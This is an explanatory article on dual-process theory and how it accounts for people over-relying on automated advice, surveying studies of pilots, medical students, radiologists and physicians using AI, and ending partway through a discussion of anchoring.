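# Dual-process theory (System 1 and System 2) as an explanation of over-reliance on automated systems

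## What are System 1 and System 2, and what is over-reliance on a machine?

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories that divide human thinking into two kinds. One is intuitive and usually fast. A fluent reader, for example, understands the word "stop" on a road sign without trying. The other is deliberate and usually slow. The same reader needs effort and attention to multiply 23 by 14 in her head. Most people know them as System 1 and System 2, the names used in psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Over-reliance on a machine means accepting its output when the output is wrong, as when a doctor adopts a computer's mistaken diagnosis. Researchers often explain such errors with dual-process theory. They argue that the person accepts the machine's answer intuitively, and that the deliberation that might have exposed the mistake either never starts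 or starts but fails.

AI engineers have borrowed these terms. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls fast classifiers "System 1" models and large language models "System 2" machines. Here, both terms refer to human thinking.

### From a card puzzle to two systems

The idea that people think in two ways is ancient, and Evans and Stanovich (2013) note in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that many writers arrived at it independently. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) traces the first dual-process theory of reasoning to Peter Wason's experiments, including his four-card selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule to test is that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether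 the rule is true.

The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. About 10% of people choose those two. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. People who choose wrongly still defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed in 1975 that one process produces the choice and a different one produces the reasons. They tested the idea the following year by giving separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, telling each group that its solution was correct, and asking for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they received, and were confident in those reasons. A person reading a computer's advice is in much the same position as these participants, who were given an answer and looked for reasons to believe it, though the experiment did not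 involve machines.

Psychologists in other areas were drawing similar distinctions, mostly under other names. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen pairs of labels, including "automatic" and "controlled", "experiential" and "rational", and "impulsive" and "reflective". Keith Stanovich wanted names that favoured nobody's theory, and in 1999 he introduced "System 1" and "System 2". He and Richard West used them again in a 2000 article about individual differences in reasoning, which Kahneman credits as the source of the terms.

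Kahneman applied the labels to the research on errors of intuition that he and Amos Tversky had been doing since 1971. Their first joint article, published that year, found that trained researchers' casual statistical judgments conflicted with principles the researchers knew well. *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture, recast this work in terms of the two systems. A journal version, *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, followed in 2003, and his 2011 book introduced the terms to the general public.

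Evans and Stanovich, who had built the theory, both stopped using "System 1" and "System 2" because the terms suggest exactly two systems in the brain, when intuition plainly draws on many. They went back to the older terms, "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. Their joint 2013 paper defends the distinction but rejects much of what others had attached to it. It became the second most cited of the papers that Sage's journals published that year, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024). The popular labels are still in use, and they do no harm as long as "System 1" means Type 1 processing and "System 2" means Type 2 processing, with no claim about where in the brain either happens.

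### Defining features and typical ones

Evans and Stanovich define the two systems narrowly. A process belongs to System 1 if it is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to, and if it makes minimal demands on working memory. People use working memory to hold and manipulate information for a few moments, such as the digits of a sum. A process belongs to System 2 if it requires working memory. Working memory makes possible what Stanovich calls "cognitive decoupling", the ability to hold a supposition apart from what one believes. People need this ability to ask "what if this answer is wrong?"

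Everything else on the familiar lists is a typical feature. It often accompanies the type and sometimes does not.

| | System 1 (Type 1) | System 2 (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows suppositions and mental simulation |
| Typical | Fast, effortless, associative, nonconscious, prone to bias | Slow, effortful, rule-based, conscious, more often correct |

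The difference between the two rows matters for research on machine advice because experimenters commonly measure how long people take and how often they go wrong, and neither measure shows which system a person used. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that fast thinking must be Type 1, and another that Type 1 is always to blame for bias while Type 2 always gives the right answer. Rules practised for years become autonomous, so an expert's snap judgment can be excellent. Deliberate thinking can be quick and careless, and, as Kahneman points out, it can also follow a bad rule. Intuition does well where familiar cues are reliable, and badly where there are no such cues or where somebody has arranged them for profit, as in advertising.

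A better test is to interfere with working memory and see how people's answers change. Experimenters have done this with "belief bias", the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 study, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. One argument was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion (some millionaires are not rich people). People also accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but 56% of those with unbelievable ones. When later experimenters put people under time pressure, or had them hold other material in memory while they reasoned, logical accuracy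 fell and reliance on belief rose. If the extra burden had merely made the task harder, we would expect more guessing, which would have weakened the influence of belief as well as logic.

That is decent evidence that working memory has a specific role in reasoning, but much weaker evidence that all the typical features occur together, which critics dispute. Evans himself conceded that a sceptic might see working memory as the only firm foundation for dual-process theories.

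### How the two are supposed to interact

Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two kinds of thinking combine. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold a default-interventionist model, in which System 1 quickly supplies a default answer. That answer stands unless the person deliberates and replaces it, which is called override. In the rival parallel-competitive model, which Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both kinds of processing start together and each produces a response. If the responses clash, the person has to resolve the conflict.

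Sloman's parallel model fits the ordinary experience of sometimes feeling pulled towards an answer one knows to be wrong, as if holding two answers at once. Evans and Stanovich object that intuition is usually far quicker than deliberation, so in a parallel model it would have to wait for deliberation at every decision. They also argue that working memory is too limited to be used for everything, so people have to reserve it for what matters most. They conclude that most behaviour follows the intuitive default, and that people deliberate only when difficulty, novelty and motivation together give them reason to.

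Whether people rethink a first answer depends partly on how right it feels. People who are confident in an initial answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Rethinking also depends on a person's general inclination to check and on their ability to carry a correction through once it has begun. Stanovich sharply separates these last two influences, arguing that thinking dispositions determine whether someone starts to deliberate and mental ability determines whether they can sustain it. Consistent with this distinction, a 2010 experiment by Evans and colleagues found that participants of higher ability suppressed belief bias better than others only when they were specifically instructed to reason logically.

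Over-reliance is different under each model. On the default-interventionist view, a machine's wrong answer can become the default without any deliberation following. On the parallel view, some deliberation always takes place, so the error means that its result either was overridden or agreed with the machine. The usual explanation of over-reliance, that deliberation never starts, assumes the default-interventionist view.

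### The bat and the ball

A short arithmetic problem has become the standard illustration of dual-process theory. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, for a total of $1.10. Shane Frederick, who devised the problem, found that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Such students can easily do the arithmetic, and checking the answer takes seconds. Kahneman infers that they answered without checking, and that System 2 monitors the output of System 1 only lightly.

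On the default-interventionist reading, ten cents comes to mind automatically because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and ten cents seems a plausible price for a ball. A person who tests this answer discovers that it conflicts with the problem and works out the right one. Every such mistake therefore involves two failures, producing the wrong answer and not catching it. The percentages alone cannot establish the second failure, because they record only what the students answered, and a student who checked badly looks the same in the data as one who never checked. Measuring how often deliberation corrects a wrong first answer requires a different kind of experiment.

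In 2005 Frederick published the problem with two others as the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, how many days does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting answer is 24, but the correct answer is 47. Researchers use the score to measure how readily someone overrides a tempting answer. The measure is imperfect because skill with numbers also raises the score and many research participants have seen the questions before. Researchers also disagree about whether the test measures reflection or just general mental ability.

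The CRT measures performance, while Need for Cognition, a questionnaire that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In Stanovich's scheme it is one of the thinking dispositions, so it should help to predict whether someone starts to deliberate. People who score low on it are more likely to over-rely on AI, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

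### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed a mechanism they called attribute substitution to explain why intuition produces wrong answers that feel right. A person sets out to judge something that is hard to assess (the target attribute), but something related (the heuristic attribute) comes to mind more easily. The person judges that instead and gives the result as an answer to the original question. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

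The clearest demonstration that people judge probability by similarity predates dual-process theory. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky described a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent, orderly and uncreative, with a weakness for corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third, made up of graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The third group was also told that the sketch dated from Tom's schooldays and was based on personality tests of dubious validity, which gave them good reason to rely on the size of the fields instead. Yet their average likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the first group's resemblance rankings, even though Tom had more in common with students in the smaller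 fields.

Substitution is hard to catch because, Kahneman argues, the participants understood the question but did not notice that they were answering a different one. He did not apply the idea to machine advice there, but it extends readily. When it is very hard to judge whether a computer's answer is correct, a person may instead judge whether it sounds competent, which is easy. Anchoring is a related effect that falls outside the definition of substitution. In anchoring, a value seen first pulls the later judgment towards it. The person still judges the right attribute, but with that value too prominent in mind. A machine's suggestion could mislead through either substitution or anchoring.

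### What counts as over-reliance

In research on people and automation, automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing information oneself. It shows up in two kinds of error. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that recommends doses and warns of dangerous drug combinations. If the software recommends the wrong dose and the pharmacist dispenses it, the pharmacist has made a commission error, which means following wrong advice. If the software fails to warn of a dangerous combination and the pharmacist therefore doesn't check for one, the pharmacist has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

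Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew much the same contrast in 1997 with the words "misuse" and "disuse". Some definitions are wider. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing a machine a task that one should have kept, which is hard to score because there may be no wrong answer. Most experiments measure over-reliance in the narrower sense.

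On either definition, over-reliance is a behavior and trust is a feeling, so a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or think highly of it and still check every answer. Over-reliance is also distinct from automation bias, although many writers treat them as the same thing. Automation bias means that the person reached a decision without deliberating, whereas over-reliance means only that they accepted a wrong answer. Someone who examines a machine's advice carefully and still accepts a wrong answer has over-relied without automation bias, so counting wrong acceptances cannot by itself show that deliberation was missing.

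The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes as following a system's advice when it is correct and not when it is incorrect. The review also cites a stricter definition, which requires the person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from a machine that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but does not meet the stricter definition because they never distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

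### Working through the numbers

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Its user follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (80 cases) | 76 | 4 (under-reliance) |
| Machine wrong (20 cases) | 15 (over-reliance) | 5 |

The rate of over-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the rate of under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If the user replaces each of the 5 rejected wrong answers with the right one, the user and the machine together are right in 76 + 5 = 81 cases, one more than the machine alone, even though the user seems very credulous.

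In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *u* the rate of under-reliance, *o* the rate of over-reliance, and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user goes on to correct. If each case has a single right answer, then

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c*

which here gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.81. The last factor is easy to overlook. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one, so *c* is 1. In a task with many possible answers a user may see that the machine is wrong and have nothing better to offer. The user in the example beats the machine only by correcting all 5. With 4 corrected the two are level at 80, and with none corrected joint accuracy drops to 76%.

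A warier user might follow 60 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance then falls from 75% to 25%, but under-reliance rises from 5% to 25%, and joint accuracy is at best 60 + 15 = 75%. Because the machine gives four right answers for every wrong one, each percentage point of under-reliance accounts for four times as many mistakes as a point of over-reliance. An experiment that reports only the over-reliance rate leaves out the right answers rejected through extra caution. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies measured over-reliance, while only 8 measured under-reliance. The reported rate also depends on the denominator. The credulous user's 15 mistakes are 75% of the machine's wrong answers, about 16% of the answers that the user accepted, and 15% of all cases.

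The 15 accepted errors also do not show what the user would have answered alone, which matters for psychological explanations. Suppose that in 10 of them the user had already reached the same wrong answer before seeing the machine's, and in the other 5 the user began with the right answer and gave it up. The advice did damage only in those 5, which are also the only cases where the user had a correct answer of their own to compare with the machine's. In the other 10, the two answers matched, which gave the user no reason to stop and think.

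To tell such cases apart, most experimenters now ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then allow a revision; 20 of the 22 studies in the review used a multi-step procedure like this. They can then count how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite bad advice, and how often people who were initially wrong switch to good advice. If the user in the example also started out right in the 5 cases where she rejected the machine's error, she was initially right in 10 of the 20 cases that the machine got wrong, and kept her answer in half of them. However, this procedure makes people work on the problem before they see the advice, which someone whose software displays a suggestion immediately may never do.

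## Why would people, trained professionals included, accept a machine's wrong answer?

The dual-process explanation of over-reliance starts with the fact that a person whose software shows a suggestion straight away has no answer of their own that could conflict with it. Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied computerised flying in the 1990s, built this explanation's central idea into their definition of automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance, a heuristic being a mental shortcut.

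### How advice becomes an answer

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with chest pain, and the software suggests a strained muscle. In fact the patient is having a heart attack. On the dual-process explanation, a doctor could come to accept the suggestion like this:

1. The advice arrives, and she understands it at once and without effort.
2. An easier question replaces the hard one. Whether this patient has strained a muscle is hard to judge. Whether the software is usually right is easy, so she judges that instead, which is a case of attribute substitution.
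3. She feels no conflict. The software has a good record, strained muscles are common, and nothing else she has in mind points to the heart.
4. Because nothing feels wrong, she does not start to deliberate.
5. The advice stands, and the patient goes home.

An omission error happens in much the same way, except that the doctor treats the absence of an alert as advice. She assumes that one would have appeared if something were wrong.

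This explanation applies default-interventionist theory, with a machine supplying the default answer. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call it the "cognitive-heuristic account" and trace it to the hypothesis that people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. Trusting the machine because "it is usually right" is a reasonable shortcut, since on most days it gives a doctor the correct answer without effort, but wrong advice feels no different from correct advice.

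She could still catch the mistake, but she might fail at any of three points. She may not notice a conflict, perhaps because she never looks at the heart tracing that contradicts the software. She may notice that the tracing looks odd but not act on it, because she is in a hurry or assumes the software is better at this than she is. Or she may study the tracing carefully but lack the knowledge to read it, in which case thinking for longer will not help.

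Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, which they liken to negligence, from "strong" automation bias, which they attribute to excessive trust in the machine. People show the weak form when they follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach, and the strong form when they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Excessive trust is a different explanation from saving effort, and only the weak form fits the five steps neatly. Someone who has seen the contrary evidence had good reason to feel a conflict, so a dual-process theorist has to explain why no override followed.

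Gaps in knowledge deserve more attention than they usually get in dual-process theory. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that these gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

### What the explanation predicts

If people accept wrong advice because they do not deliberate, they should accept more of it when something hinders deliberation, such as time pressure or mental load. Mental load is the better test, because the theory defines System 2 by its need for working memory. A nurse who is holding a phone number in mind while she reads a recommendation has less working memory left to question it. If the theory is right, she will follow good advice as often as before but reject bad advice less often.

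Motivation should reduce over-reliance. People who care about the result or expect to answer for it should check more and make fewer errors, if they know enough for checking to help.

Dual-process theory also predicts that the longer a machine has been right, the more readily people will assume it is right again, so they should be least likely to catch the errors of the most reliable machines. However, this prediction does not distinguish the theory from other explanations, because someone who deliberately reasoned that a reliable machine was not worth checking would behave the same way.

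Placing the contrary evidence in front of people should also show whether they fail to look at it or look and still defer to the machine. It should prevent most of the errors if they are not looking, but make little difference if they are deferring.

### Pilots and the engine fire

The best-known evidence comes from a flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which crews handled an engine emergency using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots using the automated checklist followed this advice, while 25% of those using the paper checklist made the same error.

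The experimenters also asked some crews to carry out the steps from memory. They concluded that this discourages pilots from gathering information, just as an automated checklist does. This result may be more interesting for dual-process theory, because a memorised routine is not a machine and nobody defers to it as an authority. But as with the automated checklist, a pilot can run through it without looking at the engine instruments.

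In a later simulation, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides the alert message. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

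Ignorance cannot explain this error, because the pilots knew the rule and broke it. It is harder to say whether they failed to look at the other indicators or looked and deferred to the message, and asking them does not settle it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot may therefore sincerely report having confirmed the fire when nothing confirmed it. Wason and Evans's participants were no more reliable about their own thinking, since they found reasons for whichever solution they had received.

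The 1998 study also tested motivation. Mosier and her colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. This only partly supports the prediction, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking.

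### Do people fail to look, or look and defer?

People miss things without computers too, so Skitka set out to measure how many errors come from the automation itself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

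Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six events for which it gave no alert, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more events overall than the students without it (89 out of 100, against 84).

The students guessed, on average, that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. That fits the dual-process explanation, which requires only a rough belief that the machine is usually right. The results give less support to the idea that people stop checking to save effort. Students with the aid may have saved some effort on the gauges, but they steered no better than the others and rated the session as equally difficult and effortful.

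Students who follow a computer's wrong instruction when the gauges are right may never have looked at the gauges, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis", or may have read them and trusted the computer more, which she calls "discounting". To find out which was happening, she gave 70 students a written description of a two-engine aircraft in trouble that included the gauge readings, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off 18 times, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

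Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so a general preference for computers would have given a positive average. The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Similar experiments with a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. She concluded that people who follow wrong instructions have generally not checked the other sources.

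The result fits the prediction that errors should disappear once the contrary evidence is in plain view, but the inference is weaker than it looks. The written task removed much of the need to deliberate, because it described the conflict, gave the odds, and required students to pass a comprehension check before choosing. People who can weigh two sources sensibly in those conditions might still glance at a gauge during a steering task and dismiss it, and Skitka did not record where the students with joysticks looked.

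The car and reactor experiments also suggested a rival explanation, which is that students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In the reactor experiment, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the joystick experiment, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually indicated that none was necessary. Some of those commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action that has little to do with machines.

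Telling people to check did little to prevent errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the joystick task alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify all made no difference to errors of either kind. The only thing that helped was explaining beforehand what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Students who heard this explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

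If the students accepted wrong answers only because they failed to start deliberating, a reminder at the moment of decision should have helped. Perhaps they stopped noticing the reminder after seeing it with dozens of correct instructions. If they did still notice it, dual-process theory has to explain why knowing about the errors changed their behaviour when an order to check did not.

### Prescribing under load

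Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of mental load in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. The software either gave no alerts, correctly flagged the unsafe medicine, or missed it and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

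| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students missed the unsafe medicine about half the time without any software, so much of the 78% is probably ordinary difficulty in spotting a bad prescription. False alarms added more errors. Hardly anyone withheld the safe medicine without an alert, but nearly two-thirds did with one, even though the alert gave them a specific medicine to look up.

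To vary the mental load, the researchers made some cases more complicated, with 17 pieces of information and eight medicines instead of six and three. They interrupted others with a dose calculation that made students hold three pieces of information in memory. Neither change made a significant difference. With faulty alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complicated ones.

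That is evidence against the load prediction, but not strong evidence. Without alerts, complicated cases caused no more errors than simple ones, which suggests that they did not tax the students much. The interruption ended before the students resumed prescribing, so it did not occupy their working memory while they decided. A stronger test would have the students hold something in mind while reading the alert, as experimenters have done with belief bias.

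The interruptions appeared only when a student was viewing drug information. In the interrupted cases with faulty alerts, 116 of the 120 students were interrupted, so nearly all of them had opened the reference at least once during that case. Without alerts, the figure was only 84. Some students may have been reading about a different medicine, but 59% of the 116 still withheld the safe one, and at least some of them had probably begun checking and failed. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people consulted all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

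### Radiologists and physicians

Students might be easy to mislead because they know too little, so Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience, in an experiment that Sánchez reviews in detail. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

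| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help people got from right ones. We would need their unaided accuracy to separate the two effects. Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were far more frequent than they are with systems in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so the results fit the prediction about past reliability but do not test it.

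These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and didn't have to find a gauge or open a reference, so failing to consult the evidence is a poor explanation of their mistakes. They may have looked less carefully after seeing the suggested grade. They may also have judged the image independently and then deferred to the suggestion, or used it as an anchor and adjusted too little.

The mental shortcut behind this effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell about equally with either label. The shortcut may be something like "advice from a competent source is usually right".

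*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) extends the question to chatbots. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

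Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, marking the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since half of the second group's recommendations were sound, scores on the flawed cases presumably fell by more than these average differences. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

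Training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but this is unknown because, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so the difference again combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests that the doctors' errors could stem from diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading (handing part of a mental task to a tool), but the trial measured none of these. The evidence the doctors wrote down for and against each diagnosis doesn't necessarily show how they reached it, because a doctor could have adopted the chatbot's diagnosis at a glance and added the evidence afterwards.

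Doctors can also be too slow to take advice. In an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some physicians asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

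Dual-process theory can fit both trials, but only by letting the default answer vary. A person over-relies on the machine if its answer comes to mind first, but ignores good advice if their own hunch comes first. To predict which will happen, a researcher has to know what the person was thinking before the advice arrived, and neither trial recorded that.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

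Years of practice do not always enable professionals to sense that a suggestion is wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition and Klein admired the snap decisions of experts such as fire commanders. An expert's confidence does not show that either condition holds.

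A professional who works with a machine needs two intuitions, one about the case and one about the machine. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms may have a good sense of what a suspicious one looks like. It is much harder for her to learn to sense when the software is wrong, because its errors are rare and she may not learn of one she accepted until months later, if ever. She gets constant practice, however, in agreeing with the software and being right. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, her intuition that the software is usually right is well trained, but her sense of when it is wrong is not.

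This might explain why experience does not always protect people. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors. But in the 1998 study, as Jovchevski and colleagues point out, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Reading mammograms for years builds up first impressions that can clash with a suggestion, while flying for years with dependable automation may build the habit of waiting for an alert. That is a guess, since neither study measured what people had learned from experience.

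Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that high-technology cockpits require pilots to shift from intuition towards analysis, because they must check that the information in front of them is coherent to form an accurate picture of the aircraft. If the displays nearly always agree, a pilot can fly for years without much practice at checking them.

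## When does a machine's suggestion act as an anchor?

A person can reject a machine's suggestion and still be influenced by it. Suppose an estate agent would have valued a house at $300,000, but her software suggests $400,000. She thinks this is too high and settles on $350,000. Unlike a doctor who adopts the software's diagnosis outright, she has made her own judgment, but the software's figure has raised it. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, since the 1970s and still disagree about whether System 1 or System 2 produces it.

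### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a number can act as an anchor even when it is clearly not advice. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants whose number was 10 and 45% among those whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

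An anchor can also come from a person's own first steps in a calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which gave those who began with 8 × 7 a higher starting point.

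Later experimenters found anchoring in more consequential judgments. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) lists house appraisals, personal injury verdicts and sentencing decisions by legal experts among them. Numbers that merely happen to be in view seem to have very little effect or none, according to the blog Replication Index, which draws on replications and a meta-analysis. In the wheel experiment, by contrast, people had to compare the number with the quantity they were about to estimate. A machine's suggestion is more like the wheel's number, because anyone who considers it has to ask whether it is right.

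### Stopping too soon, or remembering one side

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. As Simmons and colleagues describe the process, a person decides whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, moves some way in that direction, and checks whether the new value seems reasonable. She keeps adjusting until it does.

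Suppose someone has to estimate the length of the Mississippi and would believe anything between 1,800 and 3,000 miles. If she adjusts upward from 1,200 miles, she stops soon after reaching 1,800, and if she adjusts downward from 5,000, she stops soon after reaching 3,000. Both answers seem reasonable to her, but they are over a thousand miles apart. Adjustment takes effort, so on this explanation anchoring is a failure of System 2, which engages but stops adjusting too early.

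Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that the effect of plausible anchors is hard to explain if people adjust only until they reach a reasonable value. An anchor that is already reasonable should leave them nothing to adjust. In an earlier experiment, plausible prices between $65,900 and $83,900 had all influenced valuations of a house listed at $74,900.

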